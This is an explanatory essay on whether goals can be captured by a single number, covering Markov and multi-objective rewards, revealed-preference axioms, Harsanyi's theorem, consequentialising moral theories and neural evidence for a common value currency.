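Inner scoring gives each possible outcome a number and averages those numbers, so it satisfies independence. Outer scoring can violate independence. For example, always choosing East and always choosing West are equally good because both have a minimum of 0, but tossing a coin between them scores 0.5. No Markov reward can reproduce this preference, because the value of the coin toss would be halfway between the values of the two fixed choices, so it could not exceed both.

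Getting the best inner score often requires memory. Suppose the robot has two parcels to deliver, one after the other. If it tosses a coin for each, each ward gets one parcel on average, so the outer score is 1. But half the time both parcels go to the same ward, so the inner score is 0.5. To get an inner score of 1, the robot has to remember where the first parcel went and take the second to the other ward.

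One general solution is to include the rewards received so far in the state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out a drawback of this approach. An ordinary policy no longer needs rewards after training, but an agent whose state includes them must keep receiving them or have a model that predicts them. Some versions also need the model during training. For cases where rewards are random and the agent uses outer scoring, Peter Vamplew and co-authors had proposed tracking the rewards the agent could have expected instead of those it received.

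Several rewards can also do the work of memory. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that, apart from degenerate cases, a list of Markov rewards can pick out any set of policies that don't involve chance. In the corridor problem, two rewards are enough:

- The first is +1 for keeping left in the north corridor and −1 for keeping left in the south.
- The second is −1 for keeping left in the north corridor and +1 for keeping left in the south.

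Keeping right earns no reward. Each acceptable policy then averages 0 on both rewards, while each unacceptable one averages 5 on one and −5 on the other. The hospital can therefore rule out exactly the unacceptable policies by requiring both averages to be at least 0, and the robot needs no memory. This works only with outer scoring, because one corridor may come up more often than the other in the coin flips on any actual run.

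### When do several rewards reduce to one?

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) takes any rule that ranks policies by their averages on several rewards. It shows that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking as that rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

The reason is that a Markov reward's value is a sum over states and actions, in which the policy determines only how often each combination occurs:

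value = sum of (discounted number of times the action is taken in the state) × (reward for it)

Each of the original averages has this form, and so does the value of any single reward that could replace them. If the ranking depends only on the averages, two policies with the same averages must have the same value. A sum of this form that stays the same whenever the averages do must be a weighted sum of those averages, possibly plus a constant.

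Skalse and Abate show that four other rules therefore fail, except in trivial cases:

- Put the rewards in lexicographic order.
- Maximise the lowest average.
- Count how many averages reach a set threshold.
- Maximise one average once another has reached a threshold.

Adding memory doesn't rescue these rules, since the theorem applies just as well to the larger set of states.

The results depend on what it means to express a goal. Skalse and Abate show that if an engineer only wants one particular policy to come out best, and that policy involves neither chance nor memory, there is always a Markov reward that ranks it first. They require the reward to match the engineer's whole ranking of policies because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment. If a robot ends up with its fifth-best policy, the engineer still wants the reward to have steered it away from the worst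 ones.

Caution about risk is also hard to express with a Markov reward. In another of their examples, one policy reliably earns 5 and another has an even chance of earning 11 or nothing. The risky policy has a higher average, 5.5, but someone might reasonably prefer the safe one. Taking the square root of each return before averaging would reverse the order, giving the safe policy about 2.24 and the risky one 1.66. But the square root of a total isn't the sum of the square roots, so the value of an extra point depends on how many points the agent already has. Skalse and Abate prove that another Markov reward can express an increasing transformation of the return only if the transformation multiplies the return by a positive constant and adds a constant.

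They identify a third kind of difficult goal, which depends on what the agent could have done. For example, a hospital might want its robot to always be able to return to its starting point, even if it never does.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal by which rankings of policies each can express. If any rule for combining the rewards is allowed, inner scoring is equivalent to assigning a number to every possible trajectory, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions. One reward is enough for this, because an engineer can choose its values so that every trajectory has a different return. The return then identifies the trajectory, so the scoring rule can assign each trajectory any number.

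Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this equivalence has little practical use. The lookup rule may give nearly identical returns completely different scores, and a learner would struggle to find any pattern in the scores.

Outer scoring can express more. Suppose an engineer wants a certain trajectory to occur at least half the time and doesn't care how much more often it occurs. If each trajectory had its own number, that trajectory would need a higher number than the alternatives, and the agent would gain by making it occur every time. An outer rule can instead give a score of 1 to any policy that reaches 50% and 0 to the rest. But the full power of outer scoring may require a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 400 rewards for 10 states and 4 actions.

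If policies can use any probabilities, a lexicographic rule can even rank them in a way that no single number per policy can represent. The obstacle is the same as with real-valued research and teaching scores, because the averages can take any value in a range. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no method of specifying goals can both express every goal and be easy to optimise. They considered only policies without memory, but report that many of the results also hold for policies with memory.

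### Objectives with different discount factors

Even a weighted sum can fail if the objectives discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

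| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the agent faces the same calculation every day, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose each objective ranks plans in a way that satisfies the axioms of expected utility and doesn't change merely because time has passed. Suppose the combined ranking must meet the same conditions, and must rank two plans equally whenever every objective does. A theorem of John Harsanyi's then implies that the combined ranking is given by a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities. Pitis shows that its discount factor would have to equal that of every objective with nonzero weight, which is impossible if those objectives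 have different discount factors.

Memory again solves the problem, and Pitis needs only one extra number for each objective. In the example, the agent can track how much each objective has already been discounted. After one day, play is weighted by 0.5 and work by 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is then worth 2.68, and starting work at once is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan.

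Under this solution, the less patient objective loses influence over time. After ten days, play has only about 0.3% of its initial weight relative to work. If the objectives belonged to two people who share a household robot, the robot would soon serve only the more patient one. Pitis also proposes a compromise that gives up some consistency over time to treat later generations more fairly.

### "Reward is enough" and its critics

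In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton go further than the reward hypothesis, proposing that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept much of this but deny that the reward can be a single number.

Silver's group argue that maximising even a simple reward can require many abilities if the world is complicated enough. An agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects would do better if it could recognise pebbles, find beaches and understand tides. It might go on to persuade people to help, or set up a company that collects pebbles. In their view, an agent with several goals needs no special treatment, because a single number can represent a weighted combination of them. They would also rather solve the general problem than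 a special case, since a general solution covers the special cases.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward is a special case of a vector reward, a list with one entry. They also point out that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. Someone who wants a balance might choose (4, 4), but no weighted sum ranks it first. If the weights add up to 1, it scores 4, while at least one of the others scores 5 or more.

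How much this matters depends on whether returns are averaged before scoring (outer scoring) or after (inner scoring). Tossing a coin between the two extreme policies averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives, so the weighted sum loses little under outer scoring. Under inner scoring by the minimum, the coin toss gets 0 and the balanced policy gets 4. But a single reward can represent inner scoring if the state includes enough memory. The example therefore counts against weighted sums of the original rewards more than against scalar rewards in general.

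Evolution seems to support Silver's position. Vamplew and colleagues themselves describe evolution as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness, and animals as having many separate drives, such as hunger and thirst. If one objective produced animals that can balance several, a program trained on one number might learn to do so too. Vamplew and colleagues answer that such a program would have to modify its own internal structure, and that building in several objectives from the start is more practical. The comparison with evolution is also weaker than either side needs, because fitness often doesn't rank types in a lasting order.

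Their stronger argument is that a sum discards the separate scores. Suppose a hospital robot receives a reward of 4 for each of two trips. The first scored 7 for speed and −3 for safety, and the second scored 2 for each. If the hospital later decides that safety should count double, the first trip is worth 1 and the second is worth 6, but a robot that recorded only the totals can't tell them apart and has to learn again from new rewards. A robot that kept the two scores separate could recalculate at once, and could even have learned good policies for many different weights in advance.

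Separate scores also help people supervise a system. An agent that maximises one number can explain an action only by reporting that it expected the highest total. If it keeps the objectives apart, it can report how much safety it lost and how much speed it gained, and what it would have done with other weights. Vamplew and colleagues propose that people regularly review and adjust these trade-offs. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate objectives could detect that the trade-off was unfamiliar and refer the decision to a person, or shut down safely if there was time.

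The agent that Vamplew and colleagues propose must still choose one policy from those it has learned, and it uses a utility function to do so. It therefore combines its objectives after learning, when people can still change how much each one counts.

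## Can every system with several proxies be redescribed as maximising one number?

An agent can keep its rewards separate, as Vamplew and colleagues recommend, and still have to pick one policy. John and colleagues allow for such systems, since they say that a regulator will typically pursue its goal with a proxy "or set of proxies". In their reply to commentators they add that, if its decisions are consistent, we can redescribe even this system as producing one final scalar. That could mean any of three things:

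- **Fixed options:** one function gives each option a number, and the system always chooses an available option with the highest number.
- **Free description:** such a function exists if we may describe the options as finely as we like, for example by adding the time, the system's history or what else was on offer.
- **Weighted sum:** the function multiplies each proxy by a fixed weight and adds the results.

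### Choosing from menus

A menu is the set of options available on one occasion. A choice rule picks out the acceptable options in each menu. It can accept several, but it has to accept at least one. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, gives the exact condition for the fixed-options claim, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference:

If the rule accepts x from a menu that contains y, it never accepts y and rejects x from a menu that contains both.

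A rule that covers every finite menu chooses according to a complete ranking exactly when it satisfies this axiom. If the list of options is finite, we can then assign each option a number by counting how many options rank below it.

To see why the axiom is enough, call x at least as good as y if the rule accepts x when the menu is just x and y. This relation is complete, because the rule accepts something from every pair. To show that it is transitive, suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. When the menu is all three, the rule accepts at least one of them. If it accepts z, then by the axiom it also accepts y, and if it accepts y, it also accepts x. So it accepts x in every case. By the axiom, it then can't accept only z when the menu is x and z, so x is at least as good as z. Similar reasoning shows that, from a larger menu, the rule accepts exactly those options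 that are at least as good as everything else there.

Amartya Sen split the axiom into two conditions that are easier to check:

- **Alpha:** an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options drop out of the menu.
- **Beta:** if two options are both acceptable in a small menu, adding more options can't leave one of them acceptable and the other not.

The fixed-options claim rules out most patterns of choice. With four options there are 11 menus of two or more. A chooser who takes exactly one option from each menu could follow any of 20,736 patterns, but only 24 of them match a ranking without ties. If the chooser follows such a ranking, an observer who has seen its choices from all six pairs can predict its choices from the other five menus.

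It doesn't require good sense, though. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1, and this person satisfies the axiom.

Choices between pairs can mislead an observer in two ways. First, circular choices pass the weak axiom, because no two of the pairs have both options in common. Houthakker's extension of the axiom to chains of choices, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* calls the strong axiom, rules out such circles. Second, choices from pairs can form a perfect ranking that doesn't predict choices from larger menus. In an example from *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023), a shopper choosing between two of four fruits always takes apples if they are offered and ranks dates last. Offered all four, the shopper accepts either apples or dates.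 Tversky's experiment couldn't have detected this second problem, because it offered gambles two at a time.

Some philosophers deny that a rational chooser has to satisfy Sen's conditions. *Rational choice* proposes a different test: any outcome a person can reach through a series of decisions they find acceptable should be among those they would have chosen directly from all the possible outcomes. This test restricts choices, but it implies neither alpha nor beta.

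### Rules for combining proxies

The table shows how the three claims apply to common ways of combining scores. "Not always" means the answer depends on which options the rule is applied to.

| Rule | One number for fixed options? | Weighted sum of the proxies? | One number with free description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | yes | yes | yes |
| Smallest score | yes | not always | yes |
| Lexicographic | yes for a finite list | yes for a finite list | yes |
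| Majority of criteria | not always | not always | yes |
| Threshold on the measure being maximised | yes for a finite list | not always | yes |
| Threshold on another measure | not always | not always | yes |
| Any option that isn't Pareto dominated | not always | not always | yes |

Majority rule breaks the weak axiom with the three universities. If it picks A from all three, that conflicts with its choice of C when only A and C are available. Picking B or C leads to the same problem.

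The two threshold rules sound almost alike. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, describe a person who acts as morally as possible unless the consequences for themselves are too bad, and then acts selfishly. A hiring committee could follow a similar rule by taking the best researcher unless that person scores below 5 for teaching, in which case it takes the best teacher. Suppose three people apply:

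| Applicant | Research | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Dunn | 7 | 6 |
| Evans | 5 | 8 |
| Frost | 9 | 3 |

If only Dunn and Evans apply, the committee hires Dunn. If Frost applies too, the committee hires Evans, because Frost is the best researcher but scores only 3 for teaching. This breaks alpha, since the committee chooses Evans from all three candidates but not when Dunn is the only rival.

Now suppose the committee takes the best researcher if that person scores above 6 for research, and otherwise takes the best teacher. This rule does have a scalar. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and teaching breaks ties, the number is:

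11 × (research score or 6, whichever is higher) + teaching score

That gives Dunn 83, Evans 74 and Frost 102. No fixed weights on research and teaching could produce the same ranking for all possible applicants. Below the threshold, one point of teaching outweighs six points of research, since (0, 8) beats (6, 7), but above it, one point of research outweighs ten points of teaching, since (7, 0) beats (6, 10).

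A committee that accepts anyone who isn't Pareto dominated violates beta. In the original hiring case, it accepts both Adler and Cole if they are the only applicants. When Brandt also applies, Adler stays acceptable but Cole doesn't. The committee can't be maximising one number, because the first result requires Adler and Cole to have equal numbers and the second requires Adler's to be higher.

This committee is still consistent in another sense, which Border calls path independence. This kind of consistency doesn't require a scalar. The committee can sort the applicants in batches and then compare those it kept from each, and however it divides them, it reaches the same shortlist, here Adler and Brandt.

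In the lexicographic row, a scalar can sometimes explain the choices even though none can represent the ranking behind them. Border considers a shopper who wants as much as possible of one good and uses a second good only to break ties. With real-valued quantities, no scalar can represent this ranking. But whatever the prices, the shopper spends the whole budget on the first good, as would someone who cared only about that good. The amount of the first good is therefore a scalar that explains every purchase. If the shopper instead wants the largest total quantity and uses the second good to break ties, Border shows that no scalar can explain the purchases.

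### Thirst and hunger

Suppose someone chooses water over bread after a run, then bread over water an hour later. A fixed function that scores just the water and the bread can explain both choices only if it scores them equally. That is a poor explanation if the runner would still have chosen water over buttered bread after the run, since the butter should have broken the tie.

A function of the product and the state of the body can explain them. Suppose thirst and hunger run from 0 to 10, and the value of a product is:

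thirst × fluid (in units of 100 ml) + hunger × carbohydrate (in units of 10 g)

For the water, juice and bread that we ranked earlier by fluid and carbohydrate, this gives:

| Bodily state | Water | Juice | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst 8, hunger 3 | 40 | 33 | 18.2 |
| Thirst 3, hunger 3 | 15 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Thirst 2, hunger 3 | 10 | 15 | 15.8 |

The runner takes water when very thirsty and bread after drinking. The function also predicts that juice, which loses in both of those states, will win at a thirst of 3. A researcher could test this, because bodily states recur and we can estimate thirst without looking at the choice, for example from the hours since the last drink.

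One function can therefore cover both bodily systems that John and colleagues treated as an exception, if the body trades off fluid against carbohydrate in a regular way.

### Descriptions that fit any behaviour

The single number doesn't have to be a sum of thirst and hunger. If we know what a machine does after every possible history, we can assign 1 to the action it takes after each history and 0 to every other action. The machine then always maximises this number. The same method works for a machine that only twitches.

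The same method can describe the university recruit, who paid the dean to swap contracts and ended up with the original one, as maximising one number. If the options are whole histories instead of contracts, the recruit got the history with the highest number.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against a common argument that theorems about consistent choice imply a very capable system would pursue goals. Shah replied that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, so the fact that a system fits one doesn't show that it has a goal. But Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the same considerations still push systems towards pursuing goals, because a system that cares about outcomes and wastes resources by its own standards has a reason to become more consistent. This seems right as far as it goes, but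 the pressure comes from caring about outcomes, and a list of ones and zeros doesn't show whether a system cares about any.

We also can't use the list to make predictions, because we can fill it in only after seeing what the machine does, and it has no entry for a history that hasn't come up. Border raises the same difficulty with the example of someone who eats a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. These meals might be three choices from one menu or a single choice of a plan for the week. If we treat a person's whole life as one detailed plan, we have only one observation, from which "almost nothing useful can be inferred".

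Many redescriptions fall between the runner's thirst and the list of ones and zeros. In a well-known example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but chooses steak when it also offers frog's legs. This breaks alpha. The usual explanation is that frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen, so the diner treats "steak from a good kitchen" and "steak from an unknown one" as different options. One ranking can then explain both choices.

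That explanation may be a discovery about the diner or just a way of saving the theory. Defenders of alpha and beta say that these conditions apply only when a change in the menu gives the chooser no information about the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* questions whether we can always identify such cases without relying on conditions much like alpha and beta, which would make the defence circular. In the diner's case, we can avoid this circularity by saying that the chef is excellent and leaving frog's legs off the menu. If the explanation is right, the diner should now order steak.

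John and colleagues need the claim that the options are fixed, because they treat inconsistent systems as exceptions. If the options could be described freely, every system would count as consistent, so requiring consistency would rule nothing out.

### Turning moral theories into maximisers

Moral philosophers have a similar debate. According to consequentialism, roughly, the right act is the one with the best outcome. On other theories, some acts are wrong even if they lead to better outcomes. Philosophers consequentialise such a theory by building a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the appeal of this project is that it keeps the attractive idea of doing what is best while avoiding the verdicts that make utilitarianism hard to accept.

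*Consequentializing moral theories* gives the recipe, which is to take whatever is relevant to whether an act is right under the rival theory and count it as relevant to how good the outcome is. Suppose Ann can stop two other people from lying by telling one lie herself, but a theory forbids it. If we rank outcomes by the number of lies, she should lie, because one lie is better than two. To match the theory, we need a ranking for Ann in which her own lies count for more than anyone else's. If the theory also forbids her from lying today to stop herself from lying twice tomorrow, the ranking has to depend on the day too.

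*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes an absolute ban on lying as roughly an infinite disvalue that each person assigns to their own lies. Infinity isn't a real number, so this disvalue isn't a scalar in the usual sense. If the outcomes are certain and finite in number, a large enough finite penalty gives the same ranking. But if avoiding even a tiny risk of lying must outweigh every other good, the ranking violates continuity, like the ranking that put survival before money.

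*Going Algorithmic* quotes Douglas Portmore's claim that any remotely plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts, and James Dreier's similar claim about every plausible moral view. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, replies that several sorts of theory can't be redescribed this way, so consequentialism isn't empty. For example, some theories say that a person can face a dilemma in which every available act is wrong. No ranking of a finite list of acts can reproduce this verdict, because at least one act always ranks highest.

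Brown also requires a consequentialist theory to use the same ranking for everyone, which excludes Ann's. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much the ranking may vary from person to person. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, had already suggested that whether a theory is agent-centred in this way matters more than whether it is consequentialist.

A theory still limits what a person may do after we consequentialise it. Ann's theory, for example, still forbids her to lie. But if we built the ranking by copying the theory's verdicts, it adds nothing to them. When Ann faces a new kind of case, she has to work out what the original theory requires before she can tell which outcome ranks higher.

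### When the number has to be a weighted sum

No weighted sum picks (4, 4) over both (10, 0) and (0, 10), as we saw with rewards. The smallest-score rule gives these options 4, 0 and 0, so it picks (4, 4) while still assigning each option a single number. The number that describes a system with two proxies therefore doesn't have to be a weighted sum of them.

In general, some set of weights puts an option first if and only if no mixture of the options beats it on every proxy. An even mixture of the two extremes beats the middle option at (4, 4), but if the middle option scored (6, 6), equal weights would pick it.

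The scale matters too. If we take the square root of each score before adding, the middle option gets 2 + 2 = 4 and each extreme gets about 3.2. This rule is a weighted sum of the proxies' square roots rather than of the proxies themselves.

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the combined number must be a weighted sum under certain conditions. Suppose a hospital has a speed department and a safety department, and all three bodies rank lotteries over policies. The theorem has two assumptions:

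- The hospital and each department rank lotteries by expected utility.
- If both departments are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the hospital.

The hospital's utility must then be a weighted sum of the departments' utilities, possibly plus a constant. If the hospital also prefers whatever both departments prefer, it can use weights that aren't negative.

The proof uses the average utility that each lottery gives each department. If two lotteries have the same pair of averages, both departments are indifferent between them, so the hospital must be indifferent too. The hospital's average utility therefore depends only on that pair. A coin toss between a policy worth (10, 0) to the departments and one worth (0, 10) has averages of (5, 5), so the hospital must value it the same as a policy worth (5, 5) for certain. But the hospital values the coin toss at the midpoint of its utilities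 for the two policies. If those utilities are 3 and 1, its utility for the policy worth (5, 5) must be 2. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, so the hospital's utility must be a weighted sum of the departments' utilities plus a constant.

The smallest-score rule must violate one of these conditions. If it takes the minimum before averaging, it ranks (4, 4) above the coin toss, although both departments prefer the coin toss. If it averages first, its ranking matches the departments' shared preference but violates independence, as in the example of the parcel and the two wards.

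Harsanyi's theorem gives limited support for a weighted sum of proxies, because it adds up the departments' utilities, which can differ from their scores. If both departments dislike risk, for example, each might use the square root of its score as its utility. Both would then prefer (4, 4) to the coin toss, and the hospital could agree with them. A proxy such as a count of rat tails also doesn't specify how to value gambles, so someone has to decide that before the theorem applies.

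An observer may be unable to describe a group as a single person even when the group maximises a weighted sum. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that a single agent's preferences over a group's totals can match a weighted average of its members' utilities only under strong restrictions. For example, each member's utility must increase linearly with what that member receives.

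### When the parts hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose Rosa and Tom each value a whole cake at 1 and half of it at 0.7. Rosa thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80%, and Tom thinks it is 20%. They could bet the cake, with Rosa getting all of it if it rains and Tom getting all of it if it doesn't. Each expects 0.8 from the bet, so both prefer it to taking half each.

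Suppose a robot decides for them by maximising the sum of their utilities with equal weights. Exactly one person gets the cake under the bet, so the bet is worth 1 in total whatever the robot believes about the weather. Splitting the cake is worth 1.4, so the robot splits it even though both people prefer the bet.

Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that this problem is general. If people differ enough in both beliefs and values, no expected-utility maximiser can respect all their shared preferences and also give weight to more than one person.

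In 2017 the AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out what a plan must look like if no other plan is better for both people by their own beliefs. Each person starts with a weight, and after each observation the plan multiplies that weight by the probability the person had given to what happened. If Rosa and Tom start with equal weights and it rains, Rosa's becomes 0.8 and Tom's 0.2. Giving Rosa the whole cake is then worth 0.8 and splitting it is worth 0.7, so she gets it all. If it stays dry, Tom gets the whole cake, so the plan carries out the bet.

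After two rainy days, with the same forecasts each time, Rosa's weight would be 16 times Tom's. The robot can still maximise one number at each moment, but that number depends on past weather as well as on what each person gets. The better forecaster gains influence, even though good forecasts don't make someone's interests more important.

### Explaining one chooser by several rankings

If one ranking can't explain a set of choices, several might. Kalai and colleagues study choosers who take exactly one option from every menu. In their account, a list of rankings explains the choices if each chosen option is the best on its menu according to at least one of the rankings. The diner needs two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

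For any N options, N − 1 rankings can explain every possible pattern of choices. Some option b is not chosen from the full menu. Each of the other options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the chooser takes an option other than b, the ranking that starts with that option explains the choice. If the chooser takes b, the menu must lack some option x, so b is the best available option on the ranking that starts with x.

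With four options, three rankings are therefore enough to fit all 20,736 patterns, while one ranking fits only 24. An explanation that allows N − 1 rankings can fit any pattern, so it explains no more than a free description does. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as the number of options grows, almost every pattern needs all N − 1 rankings. They propose using the smallest number of rankings that fits a pattern as a measure of how much has been explained.

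For some rules, the measure gives a sensible answer. Suppose a recruiting officer always hires the best candidate from whichever field has the most applicants. With three fields, the officer needs three rankings, each moving a different field to the top.

Some rules for choosing need many rankings but have a simpler explanation. Sen described a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. With 1,000 possible slices, Kalai and colleagues' formula gives 10 rankings, but it is simpler to say that the guest likes cake and doesn't want to look greedy. A voter who always chooses the middle candidate on a left-right scale would need more than 800 rankings for 1,000 candidates, but two opposing considerations that the voter tries to balance would explain the same choices. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that counting rankings is a crude measure, and that it also matters how simply we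 can say when each ranking applies.

Other models let several "selves" combine their utilities within each choice. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that such a model typically isn't testable, even if the researcher knows exactly how the selves combine, unless the researcher also limits their number. An earlier version, Ambrus and Rozen (2012), *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, adds an assumption about scale and derives a rough bound. Under that assumption, a model generally needs at most five "reasons" for each "mistake" in a person's choices.

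Researchers can also use several numbers per option to represent comparisons that are incomplete, circular or both. Hiroki Nishimura and Efe Ok do this in *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation* (2016). They arrange utility functions in groups, and x is at least as good as y if, in at least one group, every function gives x at least as high a number as y. A single group is an ordinary scalar representation if it contains one function, and the multi-utility representation we used for Patricia's careers if it contains several.

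Several groups of functions can represent a circular ranking. For the three universities, each group is a pair of functions chosen from research, teaching and outside impact. A is ahead of B on research and outside impact, B is ahead of C on research and teaching, and C is ahead of A on teaching and outside impact. These are the majority verdicts, and representing them takes three numbers for each university.

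## Is the number inside the system or only in our description of it?

A function can reproduce a system's choices without matching anything inside the system. The economist Milton Friedman compared people making economic choices to a trained billiards player, who can make excellent shots as if he had mastered geometry even if he knows no geometry. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) calls a number a formal currency if it only summarises a pattern of preferences, and a mechanistic currency if it is a quantity inside the chooser that helps to cause the choice.

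### Picking a winner without scores

Suppose a simple animal can hide, drink or eat, and a separate group of nerve cells drives each activity. The hiding cells suppress the other two groups, and the drinking cells suppress the eating cells. An observer can describe the animal's choices by scoring hiding 3, drinking 2 and eating 1, but the three suppressing connections produce those choices without any scores inside the animal.

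The difference shows up when we intervene. If we reverse the connection between hiding and eating, the animal hides rather than drinks, drinks rather than eats, and eats rather than hides, and no set of numbers fits all three choices. In an animal that stored the scores and compared them, raising eating from 1 to 4 would make the animal choose eating over both hiding and drinking. So we can look for a stored number by changing the supposed number and checking whether every comparison involving that option changes to match.

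Another test is to predict choices between kinds of option the chooser has never compared. Suppose a monkey will swap one drop of grape juice for three of apple, and one of apple for two of water. If it values everything on one scale, and every drop of a given drink counts the same, it should swap one drop of grape for six of water. If its brain held a separate exchange rate for each pair, the rate between grape and water could be anything.

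A single scale also needs less storage. A system with 500 options can store 500 scores instead of 124,750 separate comparisons, one for each pair. Sripada gives this as a reason to expect brains to use a common scale.

Real systems sometimes choose between options without computing a single number for each. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) describes how a swarm of honeybees picks a nest site. Sites differ in about 20 ways, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and not very accurately. Scouts that find a good enough site advertise it, and the sites then compete for supporters. A researcher who counted the supporters would find a number that rises with the quality of the site, even though no bee has worked out any site's overall value.

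Hayden and Niv's other example is an actor-critic learning program, in which one part estimates how good the current situation is and another learns which actions to take. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the program's weights for them may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but its weights no longer show that the fourth is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

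Sripada replies that such a program still depends on a common currency while it learns, because the size of each reward determines how much its weights change, as with the hospital robot. But a number that exists only during learning can't explain how the trained program responds to a sudden change. If the third action stops being worthwhile, the program will keep taking it until new experience changes the weights. Experimenters test animals in a similar way, by letting them eat their fill of one food and seeing whether they switch to another at once. An immediate switch is evidence against a fixed habit, although it doesn't prove that the animal compares two numbers.

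### The search for a common currency in the brain

In *The behavioural final common path* (1975), David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that an animal's drives must converge at some point. A bird can't fly to the pond and the feeder at the same time, so its tendencies to drink and to eat must be comparable at the point where one of them takes control of the muscles they share. This suggests a common currency.

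Shared muscles guarantee a winner, but the animal with three connections gets one without any currency. The argument is stronger when the outcome shifts smoothly with thirst, hunger, distance and danger, because a fixed order of suppression can't produce trade-offs like that.

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad went looking for the currency itself. In a study published in 2006, they recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while macaques chose between juices in varying amounts. The choices gave the exchange rate. If a monkey offered one unit of grape juice or three of apple takes the grape half the time, then grape is worth three times as much per unit, as Harvard University's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*,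 describe the three types of cell that the study found:

- **Offer value cells** track the value of one particular juice on offer.
- **Chosen value cells** track the value of whichever juice the monkey picks.
- **Taste cells** show which juice it picked, whatever the amount.

These three variables explained the recordings better than alternatives such as the total value of both offers. The cells also responded the same way whether a juice appeared on the left or right, so they weren't just preparing a movement. In a later study, cells for apple juice responded to it the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. Choices based on values like these have to be transitive, because an option's value doesn't depend on the alternative.

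Brain scans extend the search to people and to other goods. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher's review *The root of all value* (2012) pooled thirteen imaging studies and found that different kinds of reward activate an overlapping area at the lower front of the brain. *The valuation system* (2013) combined 206 such studies. According to the review *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, activity in part of the area follows the rate at which people trade money against looking at attractive faces, but the review still questions whether there is a common currency. In *Common Sense in Choice* (2018), Shuster and Levy asked people to choose between a safe option and a lottery, which they either saw or heard. A program trained on brain activity from the visual trials could read the value of lotteries in the spoken trials, and vice versa. The signal therefore doesn't depend on one sense, although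 the experiment didn't test it across different kinds of goods.

### Do the recordings require a value signal?

Hayden and Niv accept that brains can work out values when necessary, but doubt that this is how brains usually choose. By "value" they mean a cardinal number on a scale that covers every kind of good, and they argue that signals other than value could produce the same neural recordings.

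One problem is that neurons' responses to a reward can depend on context. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv read this as a sign of relative preference, which would be the result of a comparison rather than an input to it. But Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think that neurons adjust to the range of values currently on offer, so the same firing rate can represent different values in different contexts.

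The adjustment also makes values harder to compare across juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that offer value cells use the same range of activity for preferred and less preferred juices. Suppose grape is worth three times as much as apple and both come in offers of up to three drops. One drop of grape then produces a third of the maximum response in the grape cells, while three drops of apple produce the full response in the apple cells, even though the monkey is indifferent between them. Something later in the process would have to correct for this before the brain could compare the two. Chosen value cells may use a common scale, but they track the value of the juice the monkey chooses, so it would be odd if they caused the choice.

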